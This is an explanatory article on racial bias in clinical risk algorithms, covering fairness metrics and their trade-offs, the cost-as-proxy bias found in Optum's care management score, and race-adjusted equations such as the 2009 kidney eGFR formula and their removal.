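# Racial bias in clinical risk algorithms and medical language models

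## Risk scores, text models and what counts as racial bias

A clinical risk algorithm is a program or formula that estimates how likely a patient is to have some future outcome, such as a return to hospital, kidney failure or a suicide attempt. Hospitals use the resulting number, called a risk score, to rank patients or to trigger an action. Researchers have found that several of these tools underestimated how ill or at risk Black patients were, and that some of those patients lost care as a result. The same concern now extends to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and which hospitals have adopted very quickly.

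Risk scores are now common in hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 70% of US hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' trajectories or risks, and that 59% use it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

### How a score is built

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Its developers gather the records of past patients and choose inputs that a clinician would already have on the day of discharge, such as age, diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions. They also choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. During training, software adjusts the weight on each input until the predictions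 fit the past patients' labels as closely as possible. The developers should then test the model on patients whose records were not used in training, because a model with many weights and few patients can fit its own data very well and predict poorly for everyone else.

Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, put a step before all this. Developers, they advise, should first settle whom the model is for, what outcome it should predict and which decision it will inform. That may sound like paperwork, but a good deal of the trouble with race starts here, when the label and the decision drift apart. (One widely used care management algorithm predicted patients' costs when the decision was about their need for care.)

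A risk score is also less solid than a blood pressure reading because nobody can measure an individual's risk directly, as Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal*. A model estimates it from what happened to other people who look similar on the chosen inputs, and a different choice of inputs can give the same patient a very different score.

### From a score to care

A risk score doesn't affect a patient's care until somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the hospital flags, enrols or lists people. The threshold often depends on capacity. If a programme has enough nurses for 500 patients, the threshold falls at the 500th highest score.

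Patients can lose care because of a risk score in at least two ways. The hardest to notice is the missed flag, where the score falls below the threshold, no nurse calls, and neither the patient nor the doctor learns that a call was available. A score can also rank a patient too low in a queue for something scarce. Kidney transplants are the standard example, because race-adjusted equations made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed their access to the waiting list.

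Risk scores are also sometimes used in decisions to refuse care outright. *Introducing the Team Card* describes prediction models that informed decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic about who got intensive care and who stayed on a ventilator. Paulus and Kent describe how such forecasts can become self-fulfilling. A model trained on data from many hospitals may predict a high risk of death for the kind of patient who tends to end up in hospitals that stop treatment early, and that prediction then supports stopping early again.

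A family can contest a refusal but has almost nothing to contest when a patient isn't flagged, so missed flags tend to come to light only when researchers later compare how ill patients with the same score turned out to be.

Hospitals use text models for different tasks than risk scores. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals use AI to write up notes from recordings of visits, 42% to draft messages to patients and 32% to run a chatbot for patients. The same kind of model can read old notes or sort incoming patients by urgency. These models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which they learn from text that people wrote. Their bias may show up in a phrase or a piece of advice, with no score for an auditor to check.

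### What "race" means in a medical record

Any comparison between racial groups requires each patient's race, and medical records are an unreliable source for it. Race here is a social category. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the categories for federal data, calls them "socio-political constructs" in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) and says it did not try to define them biologically or genetically. The National Academies likewise hold in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) that race and ethnicity are poor proxies for biological mechanisms.

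The race entered in a medical record may come from the patient, or it may be a receptionist's guess. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in three Michigan health systems to state their child's race and compared their answers with the child's record. When the record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But of the children whose parents called them Black, the records listed only 71% to 91% as Black, depending on the system. In the system with the lowest share, the records listed 188 of the 265 such children as Black. Most of the others were listed as "other" (38), had a blank field (22) or were listed as White (16). Freed and colleagues note that staff who feel awkward about asking may enter their own best assessment.

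Adults' records have similar gaps. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from the medical record for 19.3% of patients, ranging from 17.7% of White patients to 35.2% of Asian patients, so an audit that leaves out patients with missing entries excludes a larger share of some groups than others. Where both sources had an entry, the entries differed for 8.0% of patients, though mismatch rates were fairly low for Black and White patients. Some of the mismatch seems to come from form design. Large practices that recorded no multiracial patients accounted for 86% of the patients listed as multiracial in the census but as one race in their medical record.

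When census and clinic records disagree, however, the census is not necessarily right. Ouyang and colleagues also compared people's answers across the 2000, 2010 and 2020 censuses, and 7.2% of those who answered more than once had changed category. Some of these changes came from people changing how they identify, some from changes in wording, and some from one member of a household answering for the rest.

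Even this imperfect measure may not remain available. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports on proposals to drop the race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. OMB (2026) has given federal agencies until March 2027, a year later than before, to submit their plans for the new categories. In Denmark, the data may not exist at all because the law prohibits or tightly restricts recording race (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). The restriction rules out most of the checks described below.

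### Three ways to compare groups

Few developers make such checks even where they can. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, cites Ingraham and colleagues, who found an equity analysis of any kind in 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision tools. One reason may be that there are several things to check, and the results can conflict.

S is the score, t is the threshold, G is the patient's group, and Y = 1 if the patient goes on to have the outcome.

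Calibration is agreement between the predicted and the observed outcome at each score. If the model gives a set of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 of them should have the outcome, and this should hold within every group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags. Computer scientists call it recall.

Sensitivity in group g = P(S > t | Y = 1, G = g)

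Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, means that the tool flags the same share of each group, whether or not its members are equally ill:

P(S > t | G = A) = P(S > t | G = B)

Suppose a crude score puts each patient in either a 50% risk bin, which the hospital flags, or a 10% risk bin, which it doesn't. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 50% bin (flagged) | 400 | 100 |
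| Of these, have the outcome | 200 | 50 |
| Patients in the 10% bin (not flagged) | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, have the outcome | 60 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 200/260 = 77% | 50/140 = 36% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 200/740 = 27% | 50/860 = 6% |

The model is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 50% of the patients who score 50% fall ill, as do 10% of those who score 10%. Yet a patient in group B who will fall ill is less than half as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Group B has fewer ill patients (140 against 260), but the model misses more of them (90 against 60). This gap arises without any arithmetical error, because the model can't distinguish most of group B's ill patients from healthy ones.

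### Why the measures conflict

This problem became famous through a dispute about criminal justice. ProPublica reporters examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used a short piece of algebra to show how they could both be true.

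Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. The people whom the tool flags correctly make up p × sensitivity of the group. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Then for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiply the two, divide by the 1 − p of the group who don't have the outcome, and the result is the false positive rate:

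FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, p is the only term on the right side of the equation that can differ. So when base rates differ, false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so no threshold could have made PPV, sensitivity and the false positive rate all match across the two groups.

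Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people without it. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases nearly holds. The result applies however the scores are produced, including when a panel of doctors estimates the percentages.

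Paulus and Kent start instead from equal error rates, using a medical test as their example. The test has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both of two groups, but 20% of people in the first group have the disease, compared with 30% in the second. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of disease in the first group and 63% in the second, so a doctor who interprets the two results the same way is misreading one of them.

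### Who bears the errors

Suppose the hospital treating groups A and B has exactly 500 places, which is how many patients the score flags. With one threshold for everybody, the programme reaches 250 patients who will fall ill. To equalise sensitivity instead, the hospital has to move about 156 places from group A's high-risk bin to group B's low-risk bin, choosing patients at random within each bin because the score doesn't distinguish between them. Sensitivity is then 47% in both groups. The programme reaches about 16 more of the patients who will fall ill in group B and about 78 fewer in group A. Equalising selection rates, with 250 places for each group, gives nearly the same result, reaching 190 of these patients in all.

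The hospital could leave selection in group A unchanged and add more places to the programme, with the extra cost falling on whoever pays for it. Matching group A's 77% would mean flagging about 577 more people in group B, roughly nine in ten of whom would not have had the outcome. Statistical analysis can be used to estimate the consequences of each option, but not to decide which is best. Paulus and Kent say that ranking the criteria requires a value judgment.

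However, the theorems are a poor reason to leave things as they are, because a model can improve even if it can't achieve parity on every measure at once. With better inputs for group B, it could find more of those 90 missed patients without leaving group A worse off.

The harm from an error also depends on what the flag is for. In sentencing, the harm comes from false positives. When a flag leads to a transplant or a nurse's phone call, most of the harm comes from false negatives, because patients want to score high. Paulus and Kent call such decisions "positively" polar. In involuntary commitment and screening for child abuse, people want to score low, so a group with many false flags has the grievance.

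Whether the score in the example is biased depends on the definition of bias. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* counts any difference in a model's results or performance that may lead to different allocation or outcomes between groups, and the score is biased by that definition. Paulus and Kent reserve the word "bias" for faults in the model, the data or the sampling, and treat the division of scarce care as a separate matter of fairness. By their definition, the score could be unbiased even if its use is unfair. This narrower definition is more helpful for finding causes because it distinguishes a model that is wrong about a group from one that is right about the group but still leaves out more of its ill patients.

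Both usages depend on the label, as does every figure in the table. If 60 more patients in group B's low-risk bin were ill but never diagnosed, the true risk in that bin would be 150 in 900, or 17%, and the true sensitivity would be 50 in 200, or 25%. The score would still appear perfectly calibrated, because the calibration check compares it with the same incomplete records used to train it.

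## Health care cost used as a measure of medical need

A score can predict its label accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. The best-documented example is a commercial tool that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the tool's scores for real patients, its inputs, its label, and records of how ill those patients turned out to be. This access, which outside researchers rarely get, let them show that the scores put Black patients at a disadvantage and work out why.

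The paper doesn't name the tool. PBS, in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, which belongs to Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### The programme and its score

Care management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to help decide who gets them. The study covers primary care patients at one large academic hospital who were on risk-based contracts, under which the hospital gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. It included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years, 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All the patients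 were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

Each year the tool calculated a new score from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their primary care doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

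The tool was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so spending was a proxy for need.

### Accurate on cost, wrong on illness

Judged against its label, the score worked well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score, C the cost that followed and E an average, then at any score r:

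E[C | R = r, Black] ≈ E[C | R = r, White]

An auditor who stopped there would have passed the tool. Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a measure of health, H, the number of active chronic conditions, and the balance disappeared:

E[H | R = r, Black] > E[H | R = r, White]

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. At the same score, Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and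 higher cholesterol.

Both formulas can hold at once because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. It was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions.

In a hypothetical example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give a score of $10,000 to a White patient with four conditions and to a Black patient with five. Both predictions are correct, but a hospital that uses the score as a measure of need will rank the two patients as equally ill.

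Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their average risk score was barely higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th.

Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including travel, work and child care, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered. Black patients also had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect of people who get treatment late. The study can't show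 how much each cause contributed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer describes their combined effect as a "wedge" between needing care and getting it.

The resulting error is called label choice bias. The researchers define it as the difference between the ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on the available label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Removing race from the inputs doesn't correct it, because the spending gap is in the label.

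### Changing the label

To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. All three were trained on the same two-thirds of the data, without race as an input. The researchers then examined the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of the remaining third.

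| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the patients, inputs and training method are the same in every row.

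The researchers call the models' performance "notably similar", which is a bit generous. The model that predicts chronic conditions captures about a quarter less of total spending than the one that predicts cost, so it would work less well for a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the two models capture almost the same share of avoidable costs (18.2% and 18.7%). The model that predicts avoidable costs captures the largest share of them. Black patients also make up a larger share of the people it selects than of those the cost model selects, probably because more of the spending on Black patients goes on emergency care.

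Developers who have only a cost label can still reduce the damage by choosing inputs carefully. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that a model trained on a proxy should leave out an input that, after accounting for the other inputs, pushes the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Distance from a clinic might be such an input. If living far away makes people sicker but also keeps their bills low, a model trained on cost would treat distance as a sign of good health.

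The 2023 version of the paper tests this on the data that Obermeyer's team released. It trains simple and complex models to predict cost, then tests them on whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could make the scores both more accurate and more equitable, contrary to the usual advice to give a model every available predictor.

### What doctors did with the score

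Optum objected that the score was never meant to be the only basis for a decision. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes a company statement that calls the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum says cost is one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

That's a reasonable description of how the programme was meant to work. In practice, the study found that patients enrolled in 1.3% of patient-years. Since 3% of scores lay above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic identification, more than half of the patients identified this way can't have enrolled, so people clearly could depart from the ranking.

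Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the enrolled group would have been 18.3% Black if the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%, and ignoring the original score and enrolling those with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2%. In a programme with 1,300 places, about the number in the study, 29.2% would mean 380 Black patients instead of 250.

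The enrolled patients also weren't noticeably sicker than patients picked at random at the same scores. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% for the random group. Doctors may not be entirely responsible for this, because enrolment also depended on the location of the patient's practice, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and other factors that the researchers couldn't see. Still, Optum's defence requires someone to correct the score before it affects care, and that happened very little at this hospital.

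### Easily confused figures

The study's most quoted result is a rise in the Black share of everyone above the 97th percentile, from 17.7% before a simulation to 46.5% after it. In their abstract the researchers call this the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which wrongly suggests that 17.7% of Black patients were getting help.

The simulation starts with the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, the two change places. The swaps continue until the patients at the threshold are equally ill. This procedure uses data on how ill people turned out to be, which no model has in advance. It also moves only White patients out and only Black patients in, so a very sick White patient below the threshold stays there.

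The 46.5% figure therefore expresses the size of the health gap. It doesn't predict what a better label would achieve, though *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* presents it that way. The researchers' own model of chronic conditions reached 26.7%. The fair comparison for that result is the 14.1% from a cost model trained at the same hospital, rather than the 17.7% from the commercial tool, which was trained on national data.

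Another widely cited figure, an 84% reduction in bias, comes from different patients and a different label. After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people and found the same pattern. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the tool's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

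This modest change made a large improvement without a new statistical method, but about a sixth of the excess remained. According to the summary that *Science* printed with the paper, however, reformulating the algorithm "eliminates" the bias, and Morse repeated that claim in her news report.

The figure of 200 million is an industry estimate of how many Americans a year are given a score by any tool of this type. *Introducing the Team Card* misreports this as 200 million people enrolled in programmes, which would be more than half the population of the United States. For the single tool in the study, PBS and KFF Health News give an estimate of 100 million in *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), while Singh and Ramamurthy give 70 million in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019). Both estimates count people with a score, and at the hospital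 in the study only about one in eighty such people was enrolled in a given year.

### Need, benefit and cost

A count of chronic conditions is a closer measure of need than spending is, but need may not be the right target either. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) traces the assumptions behind these tools. A care management programme is meant for the patients who will benefit most from it. Developers assume that those are the patients with the greatest needs, and then that the patients with the greatest needs are those who cost the most. Training the tool to predict chronic conditions instead of cost removes the second assumption, but it still assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

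The patients who need the most care are not always those whom a care programme would help most. Someone in the last stage of an incurable disease may need more care than someone with uncontrolled diabetes, but weekly calls from a nurse may help the person with diabetes far more. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Predicting benefit is difficult because it means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme, and researchers can observe only one of those outcomes for each patient.

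The best evidence would come from a trial that assigned places at random. Ordinary hospital records are a poor substitute, as *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) shows by re-analysing the released data. The paper treats chronic conditions as the true measure of illness and cost as an imperfect one, and divides patients into high and low on each at the 55th percentile. Among enrolled patients, the false negative rate (low cost despite high illness) was 65.8% lower than in the whole population, and the false positive rate (high cost despite low illness) was 72.9% higher.

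A correction based on the average patient would therefore be wrong for enrolled patients, the only people whose records show what happens with the programme. Enrolment may not have caused the difference, since the hospital did not choose patients at random and those enrolled may have differed in other ways.

Without a measure of benefit, avoidable cost is arguably the next best label. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programmes mostly prevent sudden deteriorations, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A label based on emergency visits and hospital stays is therefore close to what the programmes can change. But it also includes emergencies that no nurse could have prevented, and patients who can't easily reach a hospital may have few visits or stays on record.

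*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers want to find expensive patients to reduce total spending. For them, cost is the actual target, not a proxy, so there is no label choice bias. Whether the most expensive patients should get the places in a care programme is then a question of fairness, which Paulus and Kent distinguish from bias. This doesn't apply to the tool in the study, because its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs.

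### Diagnoses depend on access too

A critic could say that counting chronic conditions has the same flaw as using cost. A condition enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it, and hospitals record diagnosis codes mainly for billing. People who get less care will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs.

There is good evidence that this happens with diabetes. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses NHANES, a US health survey that gives every participant a blood test and so can detect undiagnosed diabetes. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group. The error was particularly large for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though the model took race and ethnicity into account.

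This objection probably strengthens the 2019 finding but weakens the repair. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. A model trained to predict diagnoses would still rank them too low, though by less than a cost model does. The blood pressure and HbA1c results are less affected by this problem because they don't depend on a diagnosis, but patients still have to come in to be measured.

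The manufacturer's 84% figure is more open to question, because its new label relied partly on predicted health and was tested only against recorded conditions.

### Evidence from beyond one hospital

Data on fully insured patients at one academic hospital are limited evidence for claims about American health care. Obermeyer himself complained in an interview on the podcast The Other 80 that medical algorithms are trained mostly on data from patients in Palo Alto, Boston and Rochester, Minnesota, who don't represent the rest of the country.

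The manufacturer's replication partly addresses this concern because it covered millions of people nationally, but all of them had commercial insurance. Singh and Ramamurthy instead used a nationally representative survey of medical spending. Among the 10% of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than White patients. Models trained on the survey to predict high spending had the same bias, and simple corrections reduced it significantly. The gap therefore has the same direction well outside the original hospital, but its size elsewhere is much less certain because each of the three analyses measured it differently.

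A more recent re-analysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the label is only part of the explanation. The researchers converted the original cost score into a prediction of chronic illness, then sorted patient-years into groups with similar predictors of illness. The converted score had no detectable error overall, but within the groups it underestimated illness for the sickest third of patient-years and overestimated it for the rest.

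The underestimate in the sickest third affected both Black and White patients. But Black patients were over-represented in that group, so they would have been disadvantaged even if the score had made the same error for everyone in it. A gap between Black and White patients also remained within the group. These two problems need different fixes. A score that better distinguished the very sick from the moderately sick would help with the first problem, including for the White patients who remain below the threshold in the 46.5% simulation.

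Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Obermeyer's team released them because privacy rules prevented it from publishing the originals. Analyzing the synthetic data can refine the account of what happened at that hospital, but it can't count as a replication at another one.

### The industry since 2019

Optum followed normal practice when it chose cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs, and that universities, non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models. Spending is well measured and already recorded in insurance claims, whereas building a good measure of health takes medical knowledge and a lot of work.

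The paper ends with plans for an unpaid collaboration to put better labels into a future version of the tool, and the hope that other manufacturers would follow. New York's regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported.

Change across the industry seems to have been slow. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer supported using algorithms to direct help to patients early but said that "a lot of the algorithms" doing so still had this bias. He discussed the industry's progress again in June 2026 on *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, a US health policy organisation. In November 2026, Runquist argued in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems were still adopting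 AI faster than they were building the means to detect inequity.

Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, described the company's current safeguards in another episode of the same series, KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026). Conway said that a board reviews AI tools with patient safety as its first principle. He also said that software may approve care automatically, but a clinician must make the final decision when the software would refuse or redirect care. This requirement applies to refusals, so it would not have caught the missed flags in the 2019 study.

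## Race as a term in clinical equations

Many older clinical formulas use race as an input, unlike the cost-based score, which put Black patients at a disadvantage without it. These race-adjusted equations give different results for the same measurements depending on the race in the patient's record. The adjustments are published and often consist of a single multiplication or a few extra points. Doctors applied some of them for decades.

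### How race got into the formulas

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) listed 13 such tools in fields from cardiology to cancer care. In the cases they examined closely, developers had used regression, a statistical method that finds which patient characteristics are associated with an outcome. Because minority patients in the US often have different outcomes from White patients, race often correlated with the outcome, and the developers included it in the formula. Jones later told a journalist that most of these tools date from the 1990s, after the National Institutes of Health began requiring the research it funded to report participants' race.

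Vyas and colleagues consider this logic defensible up to a point, but they object that developers turned a correlation into an adjustment without establishing what race stood for. They accept that separate coefficients might be justified if the groups differed genetically in some relevant way, but they think this is very rarely true because people vary more within racial groups than between them. Many of the differences more likely come from the experience of being Black in America, in which case an adjustment treats the effects of that experience as a fixed property of the patient.

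The American Heart Association gives no rationale for adding three points to the heart failure score of any patient who isn't Black, which ranks Black patients as less likely to die. A score for kidney stones also gives non-Black patients three of a possible 13 points, although a later study found that race didn't predict stones. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons says it doesn't know why race is associated with surgical outcomes. In its calculator, changing a low-risk bypass patient from White to Black raises the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%.

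Race terms raise the estimated risk in some equations and lower it in others. A lower estimate may keep a heart failure patient from getting a specialist's attention, while a higher one may make a patient less likely to have surgery. Vyas and colleagues inferred most of these harms from how doctors are supposed to use the tools rather than measuring them. The evidence about harm is much better for the kidney equation, because its result is compared with a fixed threshold and the US keeps a register of everyone waiting for a transplant.

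### The kidney equation at its threshold

Healthy kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood, so a high creatinine level suggests that they are failing. Measuring the filtration rate directly is cumbersome, so laboratories calculate an estimate, called eGFR, from creatinine, age, sex and, until recently, race. A lower eGFR indicates worse kidney function.

The CKD-EPI equation of 2009 was one of the two in common use. For a man whose creatinine (Scr, in mg/dL) is above 0.9, it is:

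eGFR = 141 × (Scr/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 [if Black]

The 2021 version has no race term, and its other constants are slightly different:

eGFR = 142 × (Scr/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8, the creatinine term in the 2009 equation is 0.175 and the age term is 0.704. The product of these terms and 141 is 17.4. If his record lists him as Black, the equation multiplies that by 1.159, which gives 20.2.

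The difference matters because US transplant candidates can start to gain waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or once they begin dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor, as the researcher Schold explains in a CU Anschutz article. The man can start to gain waiting time with an eGFR of 17.4, but not with one of 20.2.

| Equation | eGFR at creatinine 3.8 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
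|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient listed as Black | 20.2 | 3.83 |
| 2009, any other patient | 17.4 | 3.39 |
| 2021, all patients | 18.5 | 3.56 |

A Black man of 50 needed about 13% more creatinine in his blood than a White man of the same age to reach the same threshold. The race term excluded every Black patient whose unadjusted estimate lay between 17.3 and 20. A patient whose kidney function falls by 2 points a year takes about 16 months to cross that range. The older MDRD equation had a larger factor, 1.210, and would have delayed the same patient by about 21 months.

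The 2021 result falls between the two older ones. The change lowers the estimate for the Black patient and raises it for everyone else, so a White man's estimate now falls to 20 slightly later than before. Whether removing race helps patients overall is still disputed.

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, examined the delay in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The patients' eGFR fell below 20 significantly sooner when it was calculated without the race term. The common estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly, which is a reason not to treat any of the three numbers in the table as the man's true filtration rate.

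### Where the factor came from

The race term in kidney function equations dates from 1999. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), it was based on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. The equations' developers pointed to higher average creatinine levels in Black people. The term was meant to correct the error that an equation without race would make if Black and White patients with the same creatinine level filtered blood at different rates.

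The usual explanation was that muscle produces creatinine and that some studies had reported that Black people were more muscular on average. Vyas and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Hsu and colleagues that cast doubt on this, finding that the difference in creatinine went "beyond nutritional status and body composition". Even if the average difference in muscle were real, it would have been an odd reason to use race, since a developer concerned about muscle could have looked for a measure of it. The race factor added 15.9% for a frail Black woman and nothing for a White bodybuilder.

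The equation also requires a yes-or-no entry for whether the patient is Black. Vyas and colleagues asked how a doctor should classify a patient with a White mother and a Black father, and found no answer in the guidelines.

Craig Merritt, a patient who learned to read his own laboratory reports, concluded, "I got Black kidneys, and everybody else got white kidneys." He is one of two patients Durham (2025) interviewed for *Is the patient Black?*, an investigation published by The Markup.

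The Kidney Donor Risk Index, which predicts how likely a transplanted kidney is to fail, also included race. Its coefficient of 0.179 for Black donors multiplied the predicted risk by about 1.2. Race terms thus made a Black transplant candidate's kidneys look healthier than the measurements suggested, and a Black donor's kidneys look riskier. Since Black patients are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors, Vyas and colleagues warned that the index might lengthen Black patients' wait for a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has since removed race from the index. A monitoring report from OPTN (2025) found that the current formula puts 34.4% of Black donors in a better category than the old one would have.

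### Giving back waiting time

Durham reports that in 2017 Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston became the first hospital to drop the race factor from its kidney function equation, and that several others followed after the 2020 paper by Vyas and colleagues. In 2021 a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, then made two rules. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) gives their dates. On July 27, 2022, OPTN banned race-based estimates for its purposes. The ban did not restore waiting time that people had already lost, so a second rule took effect on January 5, 2023. It gave every kidney transplant programme a year to search its waiting list for Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, and to apply for waiting-time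 credit on their behalf. Since January 2024, programmes have had to make the same check for each new candidate.

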